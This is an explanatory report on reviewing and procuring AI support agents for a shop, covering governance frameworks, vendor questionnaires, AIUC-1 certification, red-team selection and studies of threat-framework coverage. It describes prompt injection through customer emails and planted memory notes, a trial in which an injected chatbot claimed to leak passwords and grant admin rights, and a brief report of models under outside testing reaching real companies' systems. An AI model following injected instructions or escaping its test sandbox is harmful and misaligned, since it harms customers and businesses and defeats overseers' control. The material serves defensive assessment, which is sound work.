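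Banks have reviewed risky software and statistical models for decades, and FINOS has tried to give them a shared framework for reviewing generative AI. According to American Banker's *Banker-led group shares advice on gen AI's hallucinations, other risks*, technologists at Citi, Morgan Stanley and the London Stock Exchange helped write an early draft, which covered 14 threats. FINOS (2025) counted 46 risks and mitigations in version 2.0, which refers to seven other frameworks, including those of OWASP and MITRE. Version 3 is dated 26 October 2026.

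FINOS (2025) presented version 1.0 as a playbook that a firm can fit into its "three lines of defence". In that arrangement, the business unit that wants the system manages the system's risks, a separate risk or compliance department challenges the unit's work, and internal audit checks both. For the shop, the three lines would be the support manager's team, the reviewers and an outside auditor.

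The procedure for a single use case is in FINOS's *A heuristic approach to identifying GenAI risks*. It has eight steps, given here with what each might bring up for the support agent:

1. Define the use case and context. The agent deals directly with customers, which leaves less room for error than a tool for the shop's own developers.
2. Identify the data. Names, addresses and orders go to the model's provider.
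3. Assess the model and technology. The shop can't inspect the model and depends on one vendor.
4. Consider the output and its consequences. A wrong reply can commit the shop to a refund or a guarantee.
5. Map the regulations. Consumer and data protection law both apply.
6. Examine security. The team supplies its threat table.
7. Identify controls and check whether they are in place. The result is a matrix of risks and controls.
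8. Decide, and document the decision.

Security is one of the eight steps, and the OWASP lists and ATLAS contribute mainly to it. The false guarantee would come up in the fourth step. The procedure doesn't specify a number of tests or an acceptable success rate, so two banks could follow it faithfully and reach different conclusions about an agent that had withstood 300 injection tests.

FINOS's *Governance as Code* shows how parts of the review could become automatic. It sorts potential uses into risk tiers and links them to risks and mitigations. Its build gate is a program that checks the controls each time developers prepare a new version and stops the release if one is missing. When a person must approve a decision, the software that runs the process waits for their sign-off. Every step leaves a record that an auditor can follow. FINOS demonstrates the approach on an invented loan approval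 system.

A build gate suits claims that are clearly true or false. For example, it could check on every build, with almost no effort, that the shop's daily cap is still £1,000. The finance director still has to decide whether £1,000 is a sensible amount.

Some of the framework's contributors also sell related products. Tetrate (2025), which sells AI infrastructure, announced six new pairs of risks and mitigations for agents as its own expansion of the framework. Three weeks later, FINOS described six additional pairs in version 2.0 as joint work by members and contributors. The entries may be good, but a reviewer should know that a vendor helped write the criteria.

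### Published templates and documented use

Many organisations have published material for running an internal review. KPMG's *Hidden Trust Boundaries in Agentic AI* (2026) outlines an intake form with fields for data ownership, sensitive data, encryption, monitoring, and legal, privacy and reputational risk. A proposal then passes through request, risk assessment, pre-production and production stages, and existing departments such as security and privacy adapt their usual checks. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* helps departments assess AI that they develop, buy or use, and follows the Orange Book, the government's general guidance on risk management. The government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists ATLAS, three OWASP projects and NIST's taxonomy of attacks among its references.

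OWASP's *AI Security Governance & Adoption Initiative* also offers templates, including a governance checklist for executives, lawyers and engineers, and COMPASS, a dashboard that brings together threats, vulnerabilities and defences. For financial firms, KPMG's *Deconstructing Cyber Risk Institute* describes 230 control objectives that extend NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

These are designs for a review. They don't show whether a department or bank applied one to a particular system, what the reviewers found or whether they rejected anything. A team that wants to copy a proven method would need that evidence.

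The closest thing to documented use is in FINOS's response to the Financial Stability Board. FINOS reports that banks use CALM to approve architecture patterns and that development teams following an approved pattern get approval to deploy much faster. It also refers to press coverage of Morgan Stanley. The idea is sensible, because if the shop had approved "an agent whose payments go through a capped service" as a pattern, the reviewers of its next agent could concentrate on what was different. But FINOS gives no figures for the time saved or the designs that reviewers rejected, and CALM covers software architecture in general, so this is evidence about one part of a review.

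Organisations have reasons to keep their review records private, since a list of open findings would help an attacker and a signed acceptance of risk could be awkward in court. A team therefore has few real pass marks to compare with its own. Each organisation has to decide, based on what it has at stake, whether 300 tests are enough or £1,000 a day is too much.

### Reviews as form-filling

Many engineers suspect that a process like this produces documents without improving security. A team under pressure to release can copy last year's threat table, mark every control as "implemented" and collect the signatures in an afternoon. A long control catalogue makes this more tempting.

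FINOS describes several problems with AI governance in *Governance as Code*. Compliance staff arrive after the architecture is settled, when a serious finding means an expensive redesign. Policy documents describe human oversight that the running system lacks. When somebody asks how an agent reached a decision, the answer is often "the model decided". These problems seem plausible in a large company, but FINOS gives no figures and is promoting a remedy. Nobody seems to have measured how often an AI review changes a system, or whether reviewed systems have fewer incidents.

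The usual defence of these reviews is that a good process demands evidence and names an owner for each risk. A ledger showing 20 payments and 10 refusals is harder to fake than a note saying "cap implemented", and a finance director named as the owner of a £4,000 risk has some reason to read the page. *AI and Open Source in Financial Services* (Carter and Ellison, 2026), which followed a FINOS summit of about 50 technology executives and other specialists, makes the related recommendation that firms record the behaviour of AI systems in verifiable audit trails that can support reports to the board.

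Both measures can also become form-filling. A team can attach a real test report for the wrong version of the agent, and a director who signs 40 acceptances a month will stop reading them. An organisation can check for this by submitting a system with a known fault, such as a refund cap that the software never enforces, and seeing whether the reviewers notice. Reviewers can also pick one claim from each submission and rerun the test themselves. In the shop's case, resending the 30 simultaneous refunds would take a few minutes.

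## Setting criteria for vendors

If the shop buys its support agent instead of building one, its reviewers can't simply resend the 30 simultaneous refunds. Most of the internal procedure runs into similar trouble:

- The team can't draw an accurate diagram, because the vendor keeps the design private. It might never learn that the agent stores every customer's notes in one pool.
- If the vendor rents its model, the vendor can't show anyone the training data either.
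- The vendor's terms may forbid security tests, because an attack on a system that many customers share could disrupt all of them.
- The vendor can change the product the week after the review.

The shop therefore depends on evidence that the vendor supplies. Its criteria should say which evidence it needs before it will buy.

The shop can also reduce that dependence by running the most dangerous part itself. If the refund service stays on the shop's own servers and the bought agent can only send it requests, the shop can test the £1,000 daily cap as before, whoever makes the agent. This doesn't work for the notes, which are stored on the vendor's servers.

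### Who is responsible for what

A bought agent usually involves a model provider, an application vendor and a buyer, and the Cloud Security Alliance has written separate audit guidance for each. Under *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, auditors look at training data, including the contracts that govern the use of datasets. *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* has auditors examine the vendor's security tests and confirm that audits cover the AI features and the outside services these depend on. For buyers, *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* calls for an independent assessment at least once a year, with third-party services in scope.

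For the support agent, the division might look like this:

| Threat | Model provider | Application vendor | Shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undeserved refunds | Trains the model to resist planted instructions | Enforces limits on the refund tool outside the model | Sets the limits and decides what loss it can accept |
| A planted note | – | Keeps each customer's notes separate | Tests with two accounts, or turns notes off |
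| Leaked order details | Deletes prompts on schedule | Sends the model only what it needs | Decides which data to connect |
| A worse model version | Announces changes and keeps old versions available | Retests and warns its customers | Repeats its own tests |

Problems tend to arise where responsibility is split between the vendor and the model provider. The shop has no contract with the provider, so it can't enforce the provider's duties directly. Suppose the vendor promises to delete customers' emails after seven days, but the provider keeps prompts for 30. The vendor can delete its own copies on time while the provider keeps the customers' data for another 23 days. The shop should ask the vendor to name the provider and to accept responsibility for how the provider handles the data.

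Settings cause similar trouble. For example, a vendor may offer a refund limit that is switched off by default. If the shop never switches it on, it can lose money even though the product worked as described. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, told the Financial Stability Board in its *Response to Consultation* that a provider's certificates don't by themselves show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. However, a document setting out how responsibilities are split between platform and customer is optional under AIUC's own standard, so a buyer that wants one has to ask for it, even from a certified vendor.

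### Turning a vague question into a criterion

A useful criterion addresses one threat and defines an acceptable answer in advance. "Do you comply with the OWASP Top 10?" is a poor question because the list has no pass mark. The example criterion below assumes that the vendor's software makes the refunds.

| Part | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Threat | An email persuades the agent to make an undeserved refund |
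| Question | If the model requests a refund above our limit, what stops the payment? |
| Evidence required | The setting that holds the limit, a record of refused requests, and an outside tester's report on the version for sale |
| Disqualifying answer | The limit exists only in the model's instructions, or the vendor can't show where it is enforced |
| Contract term | The vendor enforces the limit outside the model, gives 30 days' notice of changes to the model or the refund tool, allows a retest, and repays anything paid above the limit |

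The shop is asking about a case where the attack on the model has succeeded, so a vendor that replies "our filter blocks 99 percent of malicious emails" has not answered the question, and the shop can ask again.

AIUC's submission works through an example of an unauthorised refund. The evidence is the tool's authorisation settings, transaction limits and call records, plus an independent test that attempts forbidden actions. The example leaves the final decision to the institution using the agent. This matters because AIUC's standard calls for transaction caps without setting an amount, so an agent capped at £1,000 a day and one capped at £1 million could both produce the evidence. Human approval of sensitive actions is only a supplemental control.

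AIUC also warns against relying on a model's written account of its reasoning, which may not match the steps that produced its action. The shop should ask for logs of what the agent read, which tools it called and with what permissions, and what happened.

The contract term matters because the answers describe the product on the day the vendor wrote them. "Material changes" is too vague a trigger for the notice. AIUC's standard lists a 10 percent change in test performance as one example of a change that should need formal approval inside a vendor. A vendor could read that threshold in several ways, and a rise from no successful malicious emails to one in 20 might fall below it. The shop would do better to list the changes that require notice. It could start with the four that reopen an internal review and add others from AIUC's list for reassessment, such as changes to the agent's instructions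 and memory.

The shop should also check the promise to repay against the rest of the contract, because many suppliers limit their total liability to a year's fees. With that limit, a shop that pays £6,000 a year and loses £25,000 to undeserved refunds bears £19,000 of the loss. Unless the limit excludes these refunds, the shop should keep its own cap.

The threat table for the support agent has six main rows, so the shop needs about six criteria of this kind, plus ordinary questions about price and support. It can write them in a day. A vendor may still refuse to answer some, particularly if it is a large company with standard terms and the shop is small. In that case, the shop can buy a version that only drafts replies and have its staff issue refunds.

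### Weighted totals and disqualifying answers

Buyers often score each answer, multiply the scores by weights and choose the vendor with the highest total. Here are three invented vendors, scored from 0 to 10:

| Criterion | Weight | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund limits enforced outside the model | 25% | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Customers' data kept apart | 25% | 9 | 3 | 6 |
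| Accurate replies | 20% | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Useful logs | 15% | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Notice of changes | 15% | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Weighted total | 100% | 7.20 | 6.85 | 6.15 |

Vendor A has the highest score, but its refund limit is a sentence in the model's instructions. Vendor B has the second highest, but it keeps all customers' notes in one pool. Vendor C has the lowest score but is the only one without a disqualifying answer.

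A weighted total lets a strength on one criterion make up for a weakness on another. But accurate replies don't make up for a missing refund limit, because an attacker will look for the weak point and ignore the rest. Raising the weights to 35 percent for refund limits and 39 percent for data separation would put Vendor C first. However, the other three criteria would then share 26 percent, leaving little room for a third disqualifying criterion, and the next set of vendors might need different weights again.

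A simpler method is to decide in two steps. The shop first removes every vendor with a disqualifying answer, then uses the weighted total to compare the rest. This only works if the list of disqualifying answers is short, since a buyer with 40 of them will probably reject every vendor and then start making exceptions. An answer belongs on the list if the harm would be unacceptable and the shop cannot control it.

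That second condition could put Vendor A back under consideration. If the shop runs the refund service itself and enforces its own cap there, the weak limit in Vendor A's product is no longer enough reason to reject it. The shop has no similar fix for Vendor B's shared notes unless B lets it turn them off.

### Ready-made questionnaires and the STAR registry

Large vendors receive many questionnaires, so several organisations have written standard ones that a vendor can complete once and show to everybody.

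The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) turns the controls in the AI Controls Matrix into questions. One of its sample questions is whether the organisation reviews its audit policies every year. The shop would learn little about refunds from a yes. The section where vendors justify their answers and supply evidence is more useful, because the buyer can check what they say. Even with one question for each of the matrix's 247 control objectives, three vendors would produce 741 answers. Reading them all would take 37 hours at three minutes each, so the shop should start with the answers that bear on its own threats.

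Vendors can publish their answers in the alliance's STAR registry (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk). Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* sets out the levels of checking:

- At level 1, the vendor assesses itself and nobody audits the answers.
- A vendor at level 1 can add a "Valid-AI-ted" badge, which comes from an automated review of its answers.
- At level 2, an outside assessor checks the vendor, usually by extending work the vendor already pays for. This may be a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, or ISO/IEC 42001, its counterpart for managing AI. It may also be a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines a service company's controls.

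THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025) describes how the automated review uses a language model to score the self-assessment and give written feedback. The review can catch an empty or evasive answer. But if a vendor falsely claims that its software enforces refund limits, a reviewer that reads only the answer has no payment records to check the claim against. The word "validated" could lead a buyer to mistake the badge for an audit.

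The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) opened level 2 on 20 November 2025 and named Microsoft and Zendesk as the first to achieve it. Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk had already posted their ISO 42001 certificates in the registry. All of these companies are listed as sellers. Buyers seldom say publicly that a certificate decided a sale, so the registry is better evidence of who holds certificates than of how anyone uses them.

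Universities can assess vendors with the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), which grew out of their shared interest in asking suppliers the same questions. Its fourth version added questions about AI. In 2024, FS-ISAC, a body through which financial firms share threat information, published a guide to help banks and insurers assess generative AI vendors. The guide predates OWASP's agentic list, so a bank that uses it to assess an agent should check that it covers tools, permissions and memory in enough detail.

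| Instrument | Origin | Scope | Main evidence | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-CAIQ | Cloud Security Alliance | 247 control objectives for AI services | The vendor's answers and justifications | The buyer; optionally an automated review |
| STAR for AI, level 2 | Cloud Security Alliance | The same control objectives | An outside assessment | An auditor or certification body |
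| HECVAT | American higher education | A supplier's security and privacy, with AI questions | The vendor's answers | The university |
| FS-ISAC guide | Financial firms | Generative AI vendors | Information the firm collects about the vendor | The firm |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | 51 requirements for agents | Control evidence and tests of the agent | An accredited auditor and AIUC |

For the shop, the practical difference is that only AIUC-1 is built around attacks on the agent itself.

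### AIUC-1

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The July 2026 release covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An outside auditor accredited by AIUC assesses the vendor's controls. AIUC runs the technical tests every quarter and issues the certificate. The auditing firm Schellman says the certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents.

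Several requirements closely match the shop's concerns. D003 requires vendors to prevent unauthorised tool calls, and D004 requires outside experts to test the agent's tool calls at least every three months. Others cover data leaking between customers, invented answers and replies outside the agent's job. The standard also distinguishes controls a vendor "should" implement, such as rate limits and transaction caps, from those it "may" implement, such as human approval.

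Vendors of customer service agents have been among the first to adopt AIUC-1. The certification company LRQA names UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs as early adopters, and says that certification made it possible to insure ElevenLabs' voice agents. Some vendors hold several certificates. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded in August that the coding tool company Cursor listed AIUC-1, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 certificates as well as a SOC 2 report.

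Combining AIUC-1 with ISO 27001 and SOC 2 covers more of a vendor's security than AIUC-1 alone. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) compared its matrix with the second-quarter 2026 release of AIUC-1. AIUC-1 fully covered 70 of the matrix's 247 control objectives, partly covered 73 and missed 104. It deliberately leaves 97 of those 104 to ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which deal with ordinary security such as staff access and backups. A vendor with only an AIUC-1 certificate could therefore have a well-tested agent running on a badly protected server.

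In the same comparison, ISO 42001 fully covered 145 objectives and missed only five, but that doesn't make it a better test of an agent, because it certifies how a company manages AI, not how a particular product behaves. The alliance's summary ratings also need careful reading, because they reflect more than the number of gaps. It rates AIUC-1's alignment with the matrix as high and the EU AI Act's as moderate, although the Act has fewer complete gaps (85) than AIUC-1. AIUC-1 rates higher because its controls are similar in style to the matrix's and most of its gaps are intentional, but a buyer still needs to fill those gaps.

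OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), published on 25 May, is a two-way crosswalk between AIUC-1 and the agentic Top 10. A buyer worried about memory poisoning can use it to find the related AIUC-1 controls, then ask the vendor for the evidence behind them. The crosswalk also identifies eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements, including agents' identities, containment while an agent is running, and proof of where components came from.

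The July release mentions agent identities and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach) but makes both optional. A certificate under that release therefore doesn't show that an agent has its own login or runs in a sandbox, so the shop has to ask the vendor about each separately.

The most detailed independent criticism comes from Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He considers a certificate useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents, but he sees three structural weaknesses:

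- AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product, tools and data flows to certify.
- The vendor chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business.
- AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available.

Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would cost their own insurance business money. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but how far it applies depends on what the policies cover. An insurer has much less reason to test for harms its policies exclude than for harms it will pay for. It also loses nothing on a certified agent that it doesn't insure. A buyer could ask whether the agent is insured, for which losses, and whether a customer's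 losses are covered.

AIUC accredits its own auditors, whereas certifiers under ISO 42001 answer to an outside authority. BSI, the British standards body, publishes ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for organisations that audit AI management systems. NABCB, an Indian accreditation board, has turned that standard into a form, the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which includes a rule that certifiers must not let commercial or financial pressure compromise their impartiality. Vendors still pay these certifiers, so the conflict of interest remains, but someone other than the scheme's author can withdraw a certifier's accreditation.

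Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results. The dates matter because a vendor can change its model the day after a test, and nearly three months could then pass before the next one.

### What an answer or a certificate is worth

A vendor's own answer is quick and inexpensive to get, and it is as specific as the buyer's question. A certificate costs more and its scope may leave out what the buyer needs, but it comes from someone who has looked at the evidence.

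Suppose 100 vendors sell support agents, and 60 of them enforce refund limits outside the model. The shop wants to know whether the vendor it is considering is one of the 60.

| Evidence | Vendors with the control who pass | Vendors without it who pass | Chance that a vendor who passes has it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A yes on a questionnaire | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Agreement to repay refunds above the limit | 60 | 10 | 86% |
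| A certificate | 57 | 12 | 83% |
| A certificate and the shop's own test | 57 | 1 | 98% |

If every vendor says it has the control, the shop learns nothing from asking. Asking vendors to sign a promise to repay is more informative, because 30 of the 40 without the control decline and only 10 sign. In this example the promise is also slightly more informative than the certificate, since 12 vendors without the control passed the audit because its scope left out the refund tool.

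Real figures would differ, but the example shows that evidence is worth having if a vendor without the control would find it hard to produce. This is also the best argument for self-attestation, provided that the contract includes the vendor's answers and a false answer carries a penalty. Certification is more useful for things the shop couldn't verify even after a loss, such as how the vendor's engineers access customers' data. Its value depends on how often auditors pass vendors that lack the control, a rate that auditors don't normally publish.

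Both sides of this argument have a commercial interest in it. Sensiba, an accounting and audit firm, correctly points out that ISO 42001 doesn't measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, but it did so while announcing its provisional accreditation to audit AIUC-1. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* promotes certification as "credible, independent evidence", and BSI also sells audits. Vendors benefit too, because early certification lets them frame the conversation about security, as Zeltser notes.

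The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit, but it has interests of its own. It gives its members the Valid-AI-ted review for free, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* (2025), which makes membership more attractive. In June 2026, the alliance announced that companies in its registry could display the AIUC-1 trustmark (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The same announcement lists it among the standard's technical contributors, so it has helped to write AIUC-1 as well as rating its alignment and promoting its certificates.

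People who write questions for buyers can also have commercial interests. NSS Labs (2026), a product testing company, published questions for buyers of AI security products, developed with Amazon Web Services, F5 and Microsoft. The questions focus on runtime guardrails, which are controls outside the model that enforce policy while it runs, and F5 sells such products. The advice can still be good. For example, NSS Labs recommends combining detection with verification where a buyer needs certainty. For the shop, this means filtering suspicious emails and also checking every refund against the limit.

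AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance. It says in its submission that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement, and that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". If every vendor on the shop's shortlist passed the same tests, they may all share an untested weakness.

### Choosing a company to attack the agent

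If the shop has no one who can test an agent properly, it can hire a red team, a group that looks for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. The shop then has to assess the red team as a vendor too. Any test still needs the agent vendor's consent.

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* covers both consultants and automated testing tools. It separates simple systems, such as chatbots and applications with retrieval, from advanced ones that call tools or involve several agents. The support agent is an advanced system because it issues refunds and keeps notes. A vendor that has only tested chatbots might never test whether a note planted in one conversation affects another.

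Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes what the criteria treat as good and bad signs:

| Subject | Good sign | Bad sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | Tests designed for the system, with new findings | A stock library of jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safety rules) presented as original work |
| Reach | Conversations over many turns, stored memory and tool calls | Tests of the model's text alone |
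| Claims | Results that somebody else can reproduce | "One-click" testing or complete coverage |
| Serious findings | A person has verified them | – |
| Report | Connects each failure to its effect on the business | A score with no explanation of how it was calculated |

The guide also suggests measurements, such as how often jailbreaks succeed and how serious any leaks are for a chatbot, and the rate of unsafe tool calls for an agent. The shop should ask for that rate along with the number of attempts, and for the number of undeserved refunds that reached the test ledger. The finance director will want these refunds counted separately from other failed tests, such as those where the agent said something rude.

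Because an agent's decisions vary between runs, the criteria call for logs that let a tester replay every step of an attack exactly as it happened. The vendor's engineers can then see which tool call went wrong, even if the agent refuses the same malicious email the next time.

*AI Red-Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a bank to explain why a red team's tools should match the buyer's priorities. A team that carries lockpicks can test the doors, but carrying them makes it harder to test whether staff would let in a friendly stranger. If the bank was mainly worried about its staff, a clean report on the doors would give it false confidence. Similarly, a red team that brings only a library of malicious prompts could spend a week testing the support agent without ever sending two refund requests at the same time.

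OWASP (2026) lists F5 and other security companies among the new sponsors of the project that produced the criteria. The criteria favour thorough and expensive testing, which suits companies that sell it. The expense is probably justified for the support agent, but the shop's description writer needs much less testing.

The red team will handle the shop's data and may find ways to steal from it, so OWASP's criteria cover how long the testing company keeps prompts and results, who can see them, and whether it shares them with an outside model provider. They also call for sandboxes when a test involves destructive tool calls. In 2026, models being tested at an outside evaluator reached real companies' systems, so a buyer should require proof that the test environment cannot connect to anything outside the agreed scope.

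A written assurance that the sandbox is isolated isn't enough, so before the first attack the testing company can try to reach an unrelated address from inside it and give the shop the log of the blocked attempt. The test copy should contain invented customers and a refund service with no access to money. The contract should name the person who watches the test and can stop it, and state who warns outsiders and pays for the damage if something gets out.

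## What studies and incidents show about coverage

People who say a framework "covers" a threat may mean that the framework has an entry for it, that a team using the framework will find it, or that finding it will prevent harm. Each claim needs its own evidence, and most published studies examine only whether an entry exists.

In an invented example, a framework has entries for 90 of the 100 threats to a system. A team using it finds 60 of those 90, and its controls stop 40 of the 60. The framework covers 90 percent of the threats, but the team stops only 40 percent.

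### Does the framework have an entry?

In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied language models that customers rent over the internet, as the shop does for its support agent. They defined six security goals and checked how well seven groups of standards and laws cover them. They counted a goal as covered if a framework lists concrete threats or requirements for it, and as partly covered if the framework addresses it only through general governance or a neighbouring category.

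The table gives their ratings of three groups on five of the goals:

| Security goal | Example of a failure | OWASP's LLM list (2025) | ATLAS | NIST's risk framework and generative AI profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidentiality of the model and application | Outsiders extract the agent's standing instructions | Covered | Covered | Partly |
| Confidentiality of users' data | A reply discloses another customer's order | Covered | Covered | Covered |
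| Behavioural integrity | An email injects instructions | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Service integrity | The provider runs a cheaper model than the customer pays for | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Availability and cost | Long emails run up the bill | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The sixth goal is accountability, which means being able to trace outputs and audit behaviour. NIST's profile has specific actions for it.

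The gap that all seven groups share is in service integrity. Zhou and colleagues define it with two conditions that must hold for every request:

- difference between the served model's outputs and the contracted model's outputs ≤ an agreed tolerance
- amount billed = published price of the tokens actually used

Tokens are the fragments of text that providers charge for. The tolerance allows for small differences from running the same model on different hardware. The definition also requires that the model files a provider loads contain no hidden code. Of the definition's requirements, OWASP and ATLAS cover only this one, under supply chain attacks. None of the seven groups requires that customers be able to check which model answered them or how many tokens it used.

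Zhou and colleagues cite a mid-2024 audit of nine commercial providers that found 11 of 31 services running Meta's Llama models gave outputs that differed from those of the models Meta had released. The shop could address every entry on the OWASP list while its provider ran a cheaper model that granted refunds more readily.

FINOS's catalogue, which is not among the seven groups, covers a small part of the gap with its entry on unannounced model changes. The shop's nightly test emails might reveal a switch to a cheaper model, but not an inflated bill.

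OWASP, ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance all list attacks that run up costs, but none of the 50 research defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed targets them. An attack's entry in a framework therefore doesn't mean that anyone has tested a defence against it. The shop can still set an ordinary spending limit, which needs no research.

The ratings have some weaknesses. They use OWASP's 2025 list, not the 2026 edition. A second author independently coded 30 of the study's 120 research papers, but Zhou and colleagues report no similar check of the framework ratings. They also introduced service integrity because existing taxonomies lacked it, so the frameworks' poor results there are unsurprising. The goals are broad, so a framework can get full marks for behavioural integrity without describing every way to inject instructions.

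### Coverage scores and how they are calculated

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks on a three-point scale against a much finer list of 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. A language model drafted about 1,700 candidate threats for the list, and a certified specialist reviewed the results. OWASP's work on agents scored highest, at 65.3 percent.

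Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework achieves majority coverage of any of their nine categories. This conflicts with OWASP's overall score of 65.3 percent if both results use the same measure, because a framework can't score 65.3 percent overall without passing 50 percent in at least one category. The scale may explain the conflict. If scores run from 1 to 3, 65.3 percent of the maximum is an average of 1.96, just under the 2 that Nguyen and colleagues treat as the minimum to expect. On that scale, a framework with no relevant entries would still score 33 percent. Measured from the bottom of the scale, OWASP's result would be (1.96 − 1) ÷ 2 = 48 percent.

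A framework's score also depends on how an author divides up the threats. Two items in their list describe suggestions that run tools without the user's knowledge, so a framework that doesn't cover the subject may lose marks twice.

For *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025), five researchers went line by line through NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a risk toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They recorded 136 concerns, each a recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. Four industry experts checked a subset.

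The headline results are that NIST's framework leaves 69.23 percent of the risks unaddressed and that the toolkit leaves 80 percent of its high-risk concerns unresolved. Both figures are supposed to come from this formula:

gap = concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns × 100

The formula measures the share of concerns that the researchers rated as serious, regardless of whether anything addresses them. A worse document can also get a smaller gap. The paper's table lists 28 concerns for NIST's framework, 17 of them high, which gives a gap of 61 percent. If the researchers had found ten more minor concerns, the gap would have fallen to 17 ÷ 38 = 45 percent.

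The published percentages don't match the table either. The table gives 63 percent for the toolkit instead of 80, and 61 percent for NIST instead of 69. It also lists 78 concerns for ALTAI, while the text lists 28. These figures come from the first version of the paper, which Madhavan and colleagues revised in July 2025.

Another of their measures, the Attack Vector Potential Index, is highest for ALTAI, at 0.51. It multiplies each root cause's share of the concerns by that cause's share of the total risk score, then adds up the results. Vague wording is one such cause. A document with one trivial concern would score 1 × 1 = 1, the maximum, while a document with 100 catastrophic concerns spread evenly over four causes would score 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25. The index therefore measures how concentrated the concerns are in a single cause, which has little to do with exposure to attack.

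The researchers' comments are more useful than their scores. For example, they point out that the toolkit suggests mapping data flows but doesn't require it, and that it calls for "appropriate" technical measures without defining them. A reviewer can't test a system against wording like that. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that the toolkit and ALTAI were not written as security standards, but say many organisations use them that way.

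### Does using the framework help a team find the threat?

Two published trials come close to testing AI frameworks in combination:

| | STRIDE-AI trial | Healthcare threat model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | A test chatbot that read customers' emails | A health assistant, analysed on paper |
| Frameworks | STRIDE, OWASP's LLM list, ATLAS and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | STRIDE, OWASP's LLM list and ATLAS |
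| Assessors | Two reviewers classified the chatbot's replies | The two authors |
| Finding | Attack success fell from 80 to 15 percent | Threats to four of the system's 49 elements |
| Comparison group | None | None |

In the STRIDE-AI trial, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz identified injected instructions in emails as a critical threat. They sent the chatbot 50 malicious prompts three times each. They then removed markup from retrieved documents, placed markers around each email to separate it from the instructions, and tested again.

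The two changes seem to have worked against these attacks, but the trial doesn't show that STRIDE-AI helped anyone find the threat. Researchers had described this kind of injection in 2023, so a team without the method might well have found it in a chatbot that reads strangers' emails. To show whether the method helped, the trial would have needed other teams to examine the same chatbot without it.

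The success rates are also less reliable than they look. The reviewers judged the text of the replies. In one reply, the chatbot listed users' passwords and said it had made an attacker an administrator. The paper describes no check on whether any account changed, and the model could have invented the passwords. The rates for each type of attack appear to be rounded, since 85 percent of 30 attempts is 25.5.

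Nagaraja and Bahsi published their analysis of one user, one data flow, one data store and one process, and left countermeasures for later work. They did not test whether any of the threats could happen. The study still gives some support for combining frameworks, because the three OWASP entries without a counterpart in ATLAS gave them more threats to consider than ATLAS alone did.

The diagram also helped Nagaraja and Bahsi decide where to place defences. Prompt injection appeared both where the user's text enters the web application and in the model itself. Security staff would address the first with an input filter, and data scientists would address the second by training the model further. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that these groups often work separately.

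### Controlled experiments on threat modelling

Researchers have run proper comparisons of older threat-modelling methods, using measures such as these:

- precision = correct threats reported ÷ all threats reported
- recall = correct threats reported ÷ all threats present

Recall is the important measure for coverage. A team that reports one real threat and misses eleven has a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 8 percent. But recall is hard to measure, because it requires a complete list of the threats in the system.

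*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared teams that examined a home monitoring system. It measured their precision and how many threats they found, but not their recall. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), a plan for a further experiment, reports that teams in a replication did better examining the interactions between components than examining each element separately, but the difference was not statistically significant.

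*Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes a similar result for other methods. One experiment found that a visual method was better than a textual one for identifying threats, but a replication found the two equivalent in the quality of the threats and controls people identified. One favourable trial of an AI framework would therefore not be enough to recommend it over the alternatives.

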